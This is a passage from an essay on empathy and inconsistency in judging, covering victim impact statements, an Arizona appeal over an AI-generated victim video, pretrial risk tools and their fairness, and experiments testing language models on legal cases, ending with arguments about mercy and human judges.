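None of these experiments involved actual sentencing, where judges have far more freedom than when they interpret a statute. Sentencing can also include a *victim impact statement*, in which a victim or a victim's relative tells the court what the crime has done to them. According to Mind Matters (2025), the US Supreme Court in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) left the states free to decide whether to allow such statements, and many or most now let families make emotional appeals for a heavier penalty.

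Defenders of victim impact statements say they give the court information. *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, an essay republished by Libertarian Guide, quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's view that the statements offer "a quick glimpse of the life" the defendant ended. The harm a crime caused is relevant to most theories of punishment, and a judge cannot weigh harm she has not heard about. But the statements also introduce factors that seem irrelevant to what the defendant deserves, such as whether the victim had a family and how well the family members speak.

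In 1994 Robert Davis and Barbara Smith published a field experiment on victim impact statements. They randomly assigned 293 victims of robbery, assault and burglary in the Bronx to have a statement prepared for the court or not. The statements made no detectable difference to sentences. Once Davis and Smith allowed for the charge and the defendant's record, the harm to the victim did not seem to influence sentences, with or without a statement.

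Research on the death penalty suggests the opposite. In 2011 Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise showed members of the public a recording of the penalty phase of a real murder trial. Those who saw testimony from the victim's family felt more anger towards the offender and more sympathy for the family, and were more likely to choose a death sentence. Any of several differences between the studies might explain the contrasting results. The Bronx statements were written summaries in routine cases before professional judges, while Paternoster and Deise's participants watched grieving relatives and made a single decision with no guideline on how much weight to give that grief.

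In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother spoke words she had written. She had it tell Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Wales wanted "to humanize Chris and to make a judge feel".

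She succeeded. Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI" and described the forgiveness as genuine. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, but he then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains that this was the longest term available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors.

On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. Horcasitas had argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight", but the court relied mainly on a different problem. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) summarises it as one of attribution, because the video presented what Wales imagined her brother would say as though he were saying it. The video opened with an explanation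 that AI had recreated him, but it also included a claim to be a true representation of who he was. The court held that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

The judges compared the video with photographs from an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that those photographs had come close to the limit but recorded something that happened. The real footage of Pelkey in the video was also acceptable, and Wales is prepared to read the same script aloud at the new hearing. The court therefore allowed emotional material at sentencing, as long as it was what it appeared to be.

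It is unclear how the video affected the sentence. The AI figure offered forgiveness, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it ask for the maximum, yet he imposed a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted. Seeing Pelkey apparently alive and generous might have made his death seem a greater loss. Or Lang might have chosen the same term without the video, which Wales says he mentioned only once in about half an hour. The court was sure that the video "played a role" but could not say exactly how. The new hearing will not provide a clean test either, because Lang, who has already seen the video, will conduct it, according to Gault.

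The ruling controls which emotional material a judge may consider, but not how much weight the judge gives it. If Wales reads her script and Lang is moved again, he will still have to convert that feeling into a number of years.

### How much of the error is empathy's fault?

Some of these experiments allow a rough estimate. Suppose half of the participants see a sympathetic version of a case and half see an unsympathetic one, and each makes a yes-or-no decision. If *g* is the gap between the two groups and *p* is the overall proportion who say yes, the share of the variation in decisions that the difference between versions accounts for is:

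**share = (g/2)² / (p × (1 − p))**

In Batson's experiment, *g* is 0.40 and *p* is about 0.53, so the share is 0.04/0.249, or about 16%.

| Evidence | Effect | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Batson and colleagues, waiting list | 40 points | 16% |
| Spamann and Klöhn, war crimes appeal | 45 points | at least 20% |
| Wistrich and colleagues, passport case | 16 points | 3% |
| Lee and Feeley, single victims | *d* = 0.10 | 0.3% |

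Even the largest effect leaves up to four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Judges who read about the same war crimes defendant still disagreed with each other. Wistrich and colleagues cite a similar, older estimate for juries by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who concluded that the jury's sympathies caused roughly 20% of the disagreements between judges and juries over criminal verdicts.

The same reasoning applies to the length of sentences. In the 1981 survey of 208 federal judges, differences in severity and in how judges weighed the facts produced noise of between three and four years. Suppose that half of the judges who read a file empathise with the offender and take *k* years off his sentence, and the rest do not. That adds noise with a standard deviation of *k*/2. Empathy would account for half of the squared noise in the survey only if *k* were about five years, and the average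 sentence was seven years. If *k* were two years, empathy would account for less than a tenth. The judges also disagreed this much despite knowing only seven facts about each offender, which gave them little to empathise with.

Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from letting each decision-maker choose what matters and how much, and it would probably persist if none of them felt any emotion. Empathy is a smaller source of error on average, but its share of the variation doesn't show how much it can affect one person. Imagining Sheri's feelings more than doubled her chance of moving up the list, and with it the chance that another child would have to wait longer for treatment. If judges consistently feel more for defendants who resemble them, they will also be biased against everyone else, and averaging the decisions of several similar judges will not remove that bias.

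Adding structure does not automatically solve this problem. Batson's waiting list already ranked children by need and time, but most of the people who imagined Sheri's feelings overrode it. They had heard her story and knew nothing about the child they were pushing back. An interviewer who bends the rules for a nervous applicant is in the same position, unless the firm makes her read the next applicant's file before she decides.

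## Do risk tools and AI models decide better than judges?

Many American judges already receive a score from a *risk assessment tool*, a formula or model that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend. Most of the tools in use are more like Burgess's 1928 count of parole facts than modern AI. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, gives points for nine factors, such as age and previous convictions. The company that sells COMPAS, another well-known tool, publishes little about how it works, but researchers who have tried to reconstruct it think it is close to a weighted sum.

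In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these tools and ask separately whether a tool predicts what defendants will do, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool may predict better than chance but still worse than judges. Even a tool that predicts better than judges may not change their decisions, because they may ignore it.

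### How well do the tools predict?

The share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of a tool. If only 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that labels everybody safe is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the reoffenders. Researchers therefore prefer the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

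Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. A review of nine sentencing tools found AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82, or from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. If we pair each person who had the predicted outcome, such as rearrest, with each person who didn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the wrong person as riskier in about three pairs out of ten. Its score is therefore weak evidence about any one defendant, though the scores are useful for a large group.

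The AUC also does not show whether a tool's percentages are accurate, so that about 10% of the people given a "10% risk" do reoffend. Courts need to know this, but few studies check it. Courts also need to know where to draw the line between high and low risk, which the AUC does not show either. A lower cut-off leads to the detention of more people who would reoffend, but also of more who would not. Statistics cannot determine how many people who would not reoffend it is acceptable to detain in order to detain one who would.

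### What would the jailed defendants have done?

A good AUC does not show that a tool beats judges, because that also depends on how well the judges do. Even a weak tool could improve on judges who released people at random, but no tool could improve on judges who already ranked defendants perfectly. Comparing tools and judges directly is hard for two reasons.

The first is the *selective labels* problem. Researchers can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. They can estimate this from released defendants with the same age, charge and record, but the estimate can be wrong if judges also acted on something the data do not record. If judges jail every young man with a gang tattoo, for example, and the data do not record tattoos, the young men they release will be the safer ones. A researcher who takes them as typical will underestimate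 the risk of releasing the rest. Employers likewise cannot see how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

The second is the *omitted payoff* problem. A judge may have an aim that the tool does not measure, such as deterrence, so she may have chosen the right sentence even if the tool forecasts rearrest better than she does.

Simple experiments avoid both problems by asking people only for a forecast. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. This result made the tool look pointless, perhaps partly because Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they had been right, which no judge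 learns so quickly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. The descriptions also gave only a few relevant facts, without the many irrelevant ones that come up in a real courtroom.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the most careful comparison of an algorithm with real judges. It studies bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because judges have few goals there besides the outcome the algorithm predicts. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. The 2017 working paper describes the method in detail, though its figures differ slightly from the published ones.

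"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" used records of 758,027 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on part of this data to predict whether a defendant would miss court, based on age, current charge and criminal record, and then tested it on cases it had not seen. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

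This might mean that judges misjudge risk, or that they see the risk and are very reluctant to jail anyone. To tell these apart, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones, since which judge hears a case depends on little more than who is working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges ranked defendants as the model did, their extra detentions would all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest came from all over the risk scale.

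The judges might have been right where they disagreed with the model. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues used only defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. They could observe how these people behaved, so they didn't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. They removed the people the model rated riskiest, as if jailing them, until they had "jailed" an extra 6.6% of all defendants. This would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%, compared with the 9.9% cut that the second group of judges achieved by jailing the same number of extra people.

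The result doesn't seem to come from lenient judges being unusually good at reading people. The defendants they released behaved about the same as defendants with similar records whom stricter judges released.

The famous figures come from the last step, in which the researchers let the model decide every case. Because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those people would behave like similar defendants whom judges had released. They then tried the worst case, in which every defendant jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. They also repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties across the country, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure.

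| Simulation | Fewer failures, same number jailed | Fewer jailed, same number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| New York, jailed defendants behave like similar released ones | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| New York, worst case | about 14% | about 19% |
| 40 counties | 18.8% | 24.5% |

Kleinberg and colleagues call the first column a reduction in crime, but for New York it measures missed court appearances. They checked whether the model improved on that measure at the expense of something judges care about more, and found that it did not. With the same number of people in jail, arrests for new offences fell by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery fell by 13.3%. The simulations assume that judges would always follow the model.

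In a test that bears on empathy, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, then used its predictions to rank defendants for release. The model did much better than the judges, just as Dawes's models of experts had outperformed the experts. The judges could see the defendant's face, clothes and manner, information the model lacked. If this had helped them, they would have done better than the model. On average, whatever moved a judge away from her usual practice made her forecasts worse.

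Judges treated high-risk defendants leniently when the current charge was minor, and low-risk defendants harshly when it was serious. Giving too much weight to the current charge could explain both mistakes, without sympathy playing a part.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting who will misbehave. Replacing these judges' decisions with a model's where those mistakes occur was an improvement, but whether it was better to replace every decision depended on how bad one considers it to jail someone unnecessarily.

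*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides contrary evidence from 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases a defendant on a promise to return or demands cash bail. A formula turned each defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores into a recommendation. In the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25.2%.

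The formula was harsher than the judge, largely toward people who would have behaved well if released. Because of selective labels, the researchers could calculate only a range for the difference, but the formula did worse than the judge across that whole range. The pattern was strongest for non-white defendants. Llama 3, an openly available language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

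These findings conflict with New York's less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate constant and tested whether judges or the model ranked defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the formula's existing cut-off, which reflects how much risk a county is willing to tolerate. If the cut-off is too low, even a tool that ranks people well will recommend bail for too many of them. The New York model could also find combinations of facts that a short points system like the PSA misses.

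Whether the Wisconsin formula was worse overall also depends on values. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. For someone who thinks the violent crime is more than about three times as bad as the unnecessary bail, which is not an unusual view, the data don't show which is better. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

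The evidence on sentencing is thinner. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) estimated that if judges had always followed it, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same score, so the estimate could be wrong if judges saw signs of risk that the score omits, such as gang tattoos. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against extending their own result to sentencing, because deterrence, retribution and remorse also matter there and the data do not measure them.

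### What do judges do with the advice?

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the Dane County study was the first randomised trial in a real court to test whether risk scores change judges' decisions. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation only in randomly selected cases, which allowed Ben-Michael and colleagues to work around the selective labels problem with simple accounting.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a judge who has the scores and 1,000 to a judge who does not. Each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. Without the scores, 180 released defendants offend and 570 do not. With them, 160 offend and 560 do not. The judge with the scores must therefore have required bail from 20 more people who would have offended if released and 10 more who would not have. She made 20 fewer mistakes of leniency and 10 more of severity,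 so the scores reduced the total number of mistakes by 10, although nobody knows the total in either group.

In the real trial, the scores made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, and would have agreed in about 70% without seeing it. These were interim data from one county, but the estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

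Other studies also find that judges often override the tools. Whether they should depends on how often they have spotted a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether overrides add information or reintroduce human mistakes. In the 2025 version that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, a minority of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm.

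To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues collected details from the case files that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict misconduct. So some judges notice things that a tool misses, but the details that seem to have helped them were facts in a file, which a better tool could include. A court would also need to track its judges' results to find out which of them have this skill.

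Judges' sympathies can also influence how they override a tool. In Virginia, judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment, and they gave Black defendants longer sentences than it implied. Stevenson and Doleac's data cannot show what the judges felt, but this uneven leniency matters if the reason for keeping a human in charge is to allow more mercy than the formula does.

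The same thing can happen when a judge uses a score without overriding it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about a fictional offender who was either well off or poor. Seeing the same type of risk estimate lowered the chance that they would imprison the well-off offender from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for the poor one.

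Algorithmic advice may also change judges' decisions for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency to bail judges increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. She argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a released defendant attacks someone, they can point out that the algorithm advised release. The effect is much larger than the one in Dane County, and it suggests that some of judges' severity comes from fear of blame.

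### Why can't a tool be fair in every way?

In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company that made it replied that a high-risk label meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of those labelled high-risk in each group did reoffend. Both sides could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows.

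Suppose a tool labels each defendant in two groups of 100 as high-risk or low-risk. In each group, the police later rearrest 60% of those labeled high-risk and 20% of those labeled low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 50 | 20 |
| of whom rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Low-risk label | 50 | 80 |
| of whom rearrested | 10 | 16 |
| Total rearrested | 40 | 28 |
| High-risk label among those not rearrested | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

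Each label carries the same chance of rearrest in both groups, which statisticians call *predictive parity*. Yet a harmless person in Group A is three times as likely as one in Group B to be labelled dangerous. The tool scores both groups by the same rules. The gap arises because more people in Group A are rearrested, so more of them have the characteristics that go with a high score.

The company could equalise the error rates by setting a higher cut-off for Group A, but then a high-risk label would mean something different in each group. The tool cannot meet both standards unless it is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The same limit applies to human judges, who escape the accusation only because they don't give risk scores that others can check.

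The argument gets harder if rearrest figures don't accurately measure danger. If the police patrol Group A's streets more heavily, some of the difference between 40 and 28 reflects policing, and even a tool that predicts arrests perfectly will present it as a difference in danger. Missing court is a better outcome to predict in this respect, since it depends less on where the police go. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, add that selective labels are a problem here too, because measuring a tool's errors for each group requires knowing how jailed members would have behaved if released.

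Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies, which found that pretrial risk tools were about equally valid across racial groups, although three of the studies found them less valid for defendants of colour. Most of this research tested for predictive parity, a standard on which COMPAS also did well. A review that compared error rates might have reached a different conclusion.

Using a tool need not widen racial gaps. Under New York's judges, 88.9% of the people in jail belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. With the jailing rate unchanged, the first version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model would have raised that share to 90.1%. But its designers could adjust the model more precisely than a court can adjust its judges. When they set it to reduce the minority share of people in jail, crime would still have been lower than under the judges.

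### Language models on the bench

Risk tools forecast behaviour, but much of a judge's work is applying law to facts. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested language models on this work using the materials from two experiments with American federal judges. Sympathy for the defendant had swayed the judges in the war crimes appeal but not in the car accident case.

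Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of defendant and precedent. The model was significantly more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported doing so, but whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference. In this respect it resembled the law students who had taken the same test. It differed most from the judges when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In those cases, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

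Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and should influence it too, it mentioned the defendant's efforts at reconciliation after the war but treated them as irrelevant. When they asked it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, it upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons for the rule. They also asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 17 or 18 in all four versions of the case, so it could not predict the effect of sympathy on judges either.

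GPT-4o's indifference may partly result from the experiment's design. The model could not process the longest documents, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. They suggest that the summaries may have removed some subtle cues about the defendant. When they repeated the test with newer models that could read everything, sympathy affected the decisions in four of eight runs. It helped the sympathetic defendant in three of those runs and hurt him in the fourth. The claim that AI judges are immune to sympathy is therefore too strong, even for this one case.

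*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on the car accident case. An injured passenger was suing the driver for $750,000 in damages for pain and similar losses. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 chose the correct state's law in all 200 runs, while the 61 judges did so 52% of the time.

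| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Half of the cases gave the judges room to disagree, so their 52% doesn't mean they were guessing. In the Wyoming versions, a fixed rule required the judge to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the South Dakota versions, the judge had to find the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment counted only the state where both parties had lived as correct, but Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard is so rigid. Their estimates imply that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the fixed rule and 45% under the flexible standard. The 77% is the fairer comparison with GPT-5's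 100%, though it is still much lower.

Some of the judges may also have been trying to do justice. They showed a reluctance to apply the cap that GPT-5 did not, applying it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. The file described the passenger's terrible injuries, and a judge who thought it wrong to deny her two-thirds of her damages could avoid this by choosing Nebraska law. The judges did not favour the more likeable party, so their reluctance looks more like concern about an unfair rule than sympathy for a person.

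In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than professional judges, because it decided like the students and few people would think students better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they assume that whatever experienced judges do differently from students is an improvement. In the war crimes case, the judges differed by responding to a legally irrelevant fact. But Posner and Saran are right that the experiments cannot settle who judges better, because the experiments measure agreement with the law and not whether strict agreement is desirable.

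### Would the model say the same tomorrow?

A model that gives the same answer 200 times is consistent only in a limited sense. The 200 runs are like 200 interviews with one judge, which can show whether she changes her mind but not whether another judge would agree with her. If every court used GPT-5, differences between judges would disappear, but any bias in the model would affect every court.

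GPT-4.1 was consistent but not always correct. It always followed South Dakota's flexible standard and never followed Wyoming's fixed rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both parties lived. In the terms used for interviewers' scores, it had almost no noise but a large bias. Overall, it did about as well as the judges, whose mistakes were more scattered.

Other models are noisy too. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025), who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented legal disputes. They set the models' randomness to zero and repeated each question word for word, but some models still gave inconsistent answers to up to half the questions. Brandon Waldon and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in the wording of a legal question often changed the response markedly.

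Newer models may be more consistent. When Posner and Saran changed the prompt to tell GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and should consider sympathy directly, it still followed the law every time. But this result comes from one rewording of one case, which the experimenters had designed to have a correct answer.

A prison sentence has no such answer, and neither of Posner and Saran's cases involved setting a number of years. A court considering a model for sentencing could borrow the method of the 1974 experiment with fifty judges. It would give the model the same twenty files many times, changing only things that should not matter, such as the order of the facts or the lawyer's prose style, and measure how much the sentences varied. The court could call the model more consistent only if its sentences varied less than the judges' did, and it would still have to decide whether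 those sentences were right.

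## What would be lost if nobody who feels took the decision?

Suppose a court gave a language model the twenty files from the 1974 experiment and found its sentences fair and more consistent than the judges'. The court could then let the model sentence the burglar. Defenders of empathic judgment give four main reasons to leave the decision to a person who feels. That person may notice facts that the model misses, can show mercy, and could, in principle, be put on trial one day. The burglar may also have a right to be heard by another human being.

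An experiment could refute the claim about facts. The claims about the dock and the hearing don't depend on accuracy, so they would stand even if the model made fewer mistakes than any judge. Mercy is harder to classify, because people disagree about whether a merciful sentence is the right sentence or a kind departure from it.

### Facts that no form records

In *Legality and Empathy*, Lynne Henderson (1987) argued that empathy is a source of knowledge, although lawyers often treat feeling as a threat to legal reasoning. A judge who tries to understand other people's situations, she argued, hears things in their stories that she would otherwise miss. Henderson thought empathy best explained the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held that segregated state schools were unconstitutional. She saw a complete failure of empathy in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986),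 in which the Court let Georgia treat gay sex as a crime.

Many readers now agree with Henderson about both results, which makes her explanation easy to accept. *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, is a harder test. Henderson thought the Court had failed to hear some of the stories in that line of cases, but an opponent of abortion could say the same about different stories. Susan Bandes accepts this limit in *Empathetic Judging and the Rule of Law* (2009), writing that empathy helps a judge grasp what is at stake for everyone in the case but does not settle whose claim should win.

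Judges also empathise without noticing. Bandes (2015) argues in *Empathy and Article III* that understanding people like oneself takes so little effort that it passes for neutrality. She quotes Judge Alex Kozinski's dissent in a case about police who had gone up a man's driveway at night to attach a tracking device to his car: "no truly poor people are appointed as federal judges." A judge who parks behind a gate may not realise how exposed a car in an open driveway is.

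Much of the law requires this kind of knowledge. Colby points out in *In Defense of Judicial Empathy* that many American legal doctrines require judges to decide what is reasonable or how to balance competing interests. A judge can hardly decide whether a manager's behaviour would reasonably distress the women who work for him without some idea of what working for him is like.

In her 1995 book *Poetic Justice*, which West (1997) reviews in *Law and Fancy*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed that judges read realistic novels, which she argued train readers to imagine other lives from the inside. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, a teacher tells young Sissy Jupe that only 25 people in a town of a million starve to death in the streets. Sissy answers that it must be just as hard on the 25, however many others there are. The teacher's figure may be correct, but it leaves out what starving is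 like, and Nussbaum thinks data on people's circumstances and choices will always leave that out.

West largely agrees with Nussbaum but doubts that novels do as much to develop empathy as Nussbaum claims. She once wept over a newspaper report of two children who had drowned in the Chesapeake Bay, and she attributed her reaction to having young children and fearing deep water, not to the fiction she had read. If she is right, judges feel most readily for people whose troubles resemble their own, which is Bandes's complaint about the judiciary. West also worries that concern for one vivid individual can lead people to overlook everyone else, as it did for many of those who imagined Sheri Summers's feelings.

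A sceptic can agree that these facts matter but deny that anyone has to feel anything to learn them. If the burglar's daughter would go into care while he is in prison, a form could include a question about who looks after her, or a model could find the answer in the probation report. The evidence on forecasts supports the sceptic. Seeing the defendants did not improve the forecasts of New York's bail judges, and the details that seem to have helped the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were already in the files.

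Empathy may do more good among the people who design a procedure than among those who apply it case by case, because someone has to think of the right questions to include. For example, a standard application form has a space for a payroll applicant's last employer but none for the two years she spent caring for her father. An interviewer who tried to imagine those years might ask whether she handled his bills, pension and insurance claims, which is similar to payroll work. Once that question is on the form, later interviewers can ask it without having to imagine the applicant's life.

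Maksymilian Del Mar, a legal theorist in London, would say that this undervalues the feeling itself. He argues that a judge who feels compassion understands and describes another person's experience better than one who only reasons about it. He admits that compassion can also distort her understanding, so he wants her to imagine the situation from more than one point of view. Researchers could test his claim by leading half of a group of judges to feel compassion for a defendant, asking all of them to describe how the defendant sees his situation, and having him rate the accuracy of each description.

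### Could a machine help a judge imagine?

Software might supply some of those other points of view. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) summarises an article by Nathalie Smuha. She starts from Nussbaum's ideal of a judge who knows the law, recognises each party's individuality, and uses emotion and imagination to understand the case. Traditional AI seems to work against that ideal. Smuha argues that generative AI, which can mimic some human qualities, could bring judges closer to the ideal or push them further from it, depending on the AI's design and purpose and on how courts use it.

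How the judge uses a model in the burglary case could make a large difference. She could read the file and form a view, then have the model set out what each possible sentence would mean for the burglar, his daughter and the householder who no longer sleeps well. Or the model could give her a finished judgment with a moving paragraph about the daughter. That judgment may sound compassionate, but the judge has not imagined for herself how the sentence would affect anyone, and she may never think about the householder.

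Smuha recommends "frictional" design, which presumably makes the judge think before she can accept an answer. Friction would not solve the problem of invented accounts. The AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey expressed what his sister imagined he would say, and a model's account of how a householder feels is also invented unless it is based on what the householder has told someone.

### Less than he deserves

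A judge might know everything about the burglar and still want to give him a shorter sentence than he deserves. In *Mercy*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2003) defines mercy as charity towards a wrongdoer that justifies punishing him less than justice requires. He separates it from equity, which corrects a general rule that fits a particular case badly. If a guideline assumes that burglars plan their crimes, but this one wandered drunk through an open door, a shorter sentence is equity, because he deserves less. The judge can consider mercy only after working out what the burglar deserves.

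Tasioulas gives four grounds for mercy: a childhood that made it very hard to become a decent person, severe pressure at the time of the crime, a grave misfortune that punishment would cruelly worsen, and sincere repentance. He gives the example of a father who breaks the law by failing to fit smoke detectors and then loses his whole family in a fire. On Tasioulas's view, punishment exists to make an offender face society's condemnation of what he did, and this father already thinks of little besides what he did. *Equity and Mercy* (Nussbaum, 1993) ties mercy to features of the offender's life that partly excuse the crime. Tasioulas objects that this account covers a terrible childhood but not the father's loss, which came after the crime.

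Jeffrie Murphy turned the usual objection into a paradox: if mercy means departing from justice, a merciful judge is unjust, and injustice is a vice. Tasioulas replies that what someone deserves is only one consideration in deciding how much to punish them. William Ransome is less confident, and allows that mercy and justice may be irreconcilable in the criminal law.

Ross Harrison objects that mercy lets a judge treat two identical offenders differently, and that the state, unlike a private person, must be able to justify what it does. Tasioulas answers that mercy has grounds, so an offender who has just lost his family is not in the same position as one who hasn't. This defends mercy in principle, but it doesn't help a second bereaved offender whose judge was in a hurry and overlooked his loss.

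An invented example illustrates how much harm this unevenness does. Suppose 100 burglars each deserve two years, but 20 of them have grounds for mercy that make one year the right sentence, all things considered. A court that never shows mercy gives those 20 people a year too much. Suppose instead that the judges notice the grounds for mercy in only 10 of the 20 cases, and also take a year off for 4 of the other 80 burglars merely because they were charming. Ten people then serve a year too long and four serve a year too little, so the number of wrong sentences falls from 20 to 14.

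By this count, uneven mercy is better than none if more of it goes to people with grounds for it than to people without. But the ten who missed out have a new complaint, because others in their position got a year off. The complaint is more serious if those ten are mostly Black, or mostly people who find it hard to talk about themselves.

A machine might be good at fixing this. If the reasons for mercy recur, a court could tell a model to look for them in every file, so that all 20 burglars got the shorter sentence. GPT-5 might apply a rule about mercy as steadily as it applied the law in the car accident case. Any list of reasons would miss misfortunes that nobody had foreseen, but the court could also ask the model to flag unusual hardship.

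Stephen Henderson and Kiel Brennan-Marquez argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. They may be right about what the word means. Tasioulas says that leniency counts as mercy only when someone shows it for the right reasons, so a model that feels no concern for the burglar may be merely lenient. But the burglar would still go home a year earlier. If he has lost anything, it is the knowledge that somebody took pity on him, which the length of his sentence doesn't measure.

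### Could the judge ever stand in the dock?

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think that mercy depends on a principle they argued for in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), that people who judge should also be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a stranger of burglary lives under the same law and could one day face a jury herself. She has reason to think "there but for the grace of God", and her verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves. An AI judge cannot go to prison, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

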